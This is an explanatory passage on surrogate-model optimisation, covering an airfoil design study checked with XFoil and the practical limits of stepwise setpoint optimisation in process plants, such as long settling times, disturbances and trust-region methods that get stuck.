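For a short landing, removing the requirement lowered the predicted objective by 17%, but the resulting wing's upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, the aerodynamic program used as a check, produced no result at 92% of the points near the flight path. With the requirement in place, the network's median error was 3.5%.

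This is a design study and uses no flight measurements. The plant equivalent would be to check a surrogate along the whole route from the current setpoint to the new one, which would also catch some of the transient problems. This check would need a reliable confidence signal, and ensemble disagreement, one of the substitutes the paper suggests, is not always reliable.

### Gains that small steps never reach

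Suppose a plant has seven setpoints and takes three hours to settle. One round of slope measurements needs eight runs, or a full day, and 20 rounds need almost three weeks. The feed, the weather and the load would all have to stay the same throughout, or their effects would distort the measured slopes. Krishnamoorthy's method treats such disturbances as extra inputs, but then needs trials under each set of conditions. Dake and colleagues recommend using measurements taken while the plant is still settling. This would avoid much of the waiting, but it requires a model of how the plant changes over time as well as where it settles.

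A method that accepts only improvements can get stuck, however long it runs. If a better operating mode requires a second turbine, and every intermediate setting costs more than the present one, a trust-region method will reject each step towards it. Krishnamoorthy's optimiser can skip the intermediate settings, but this causes larger transients and works only within the range of its controllers' setpoints. A surrogate might predict that the other mode is worth trying, but if the plant has never run in that mode, somebody has to approve an expensive trial based on a prediction made far from the data.
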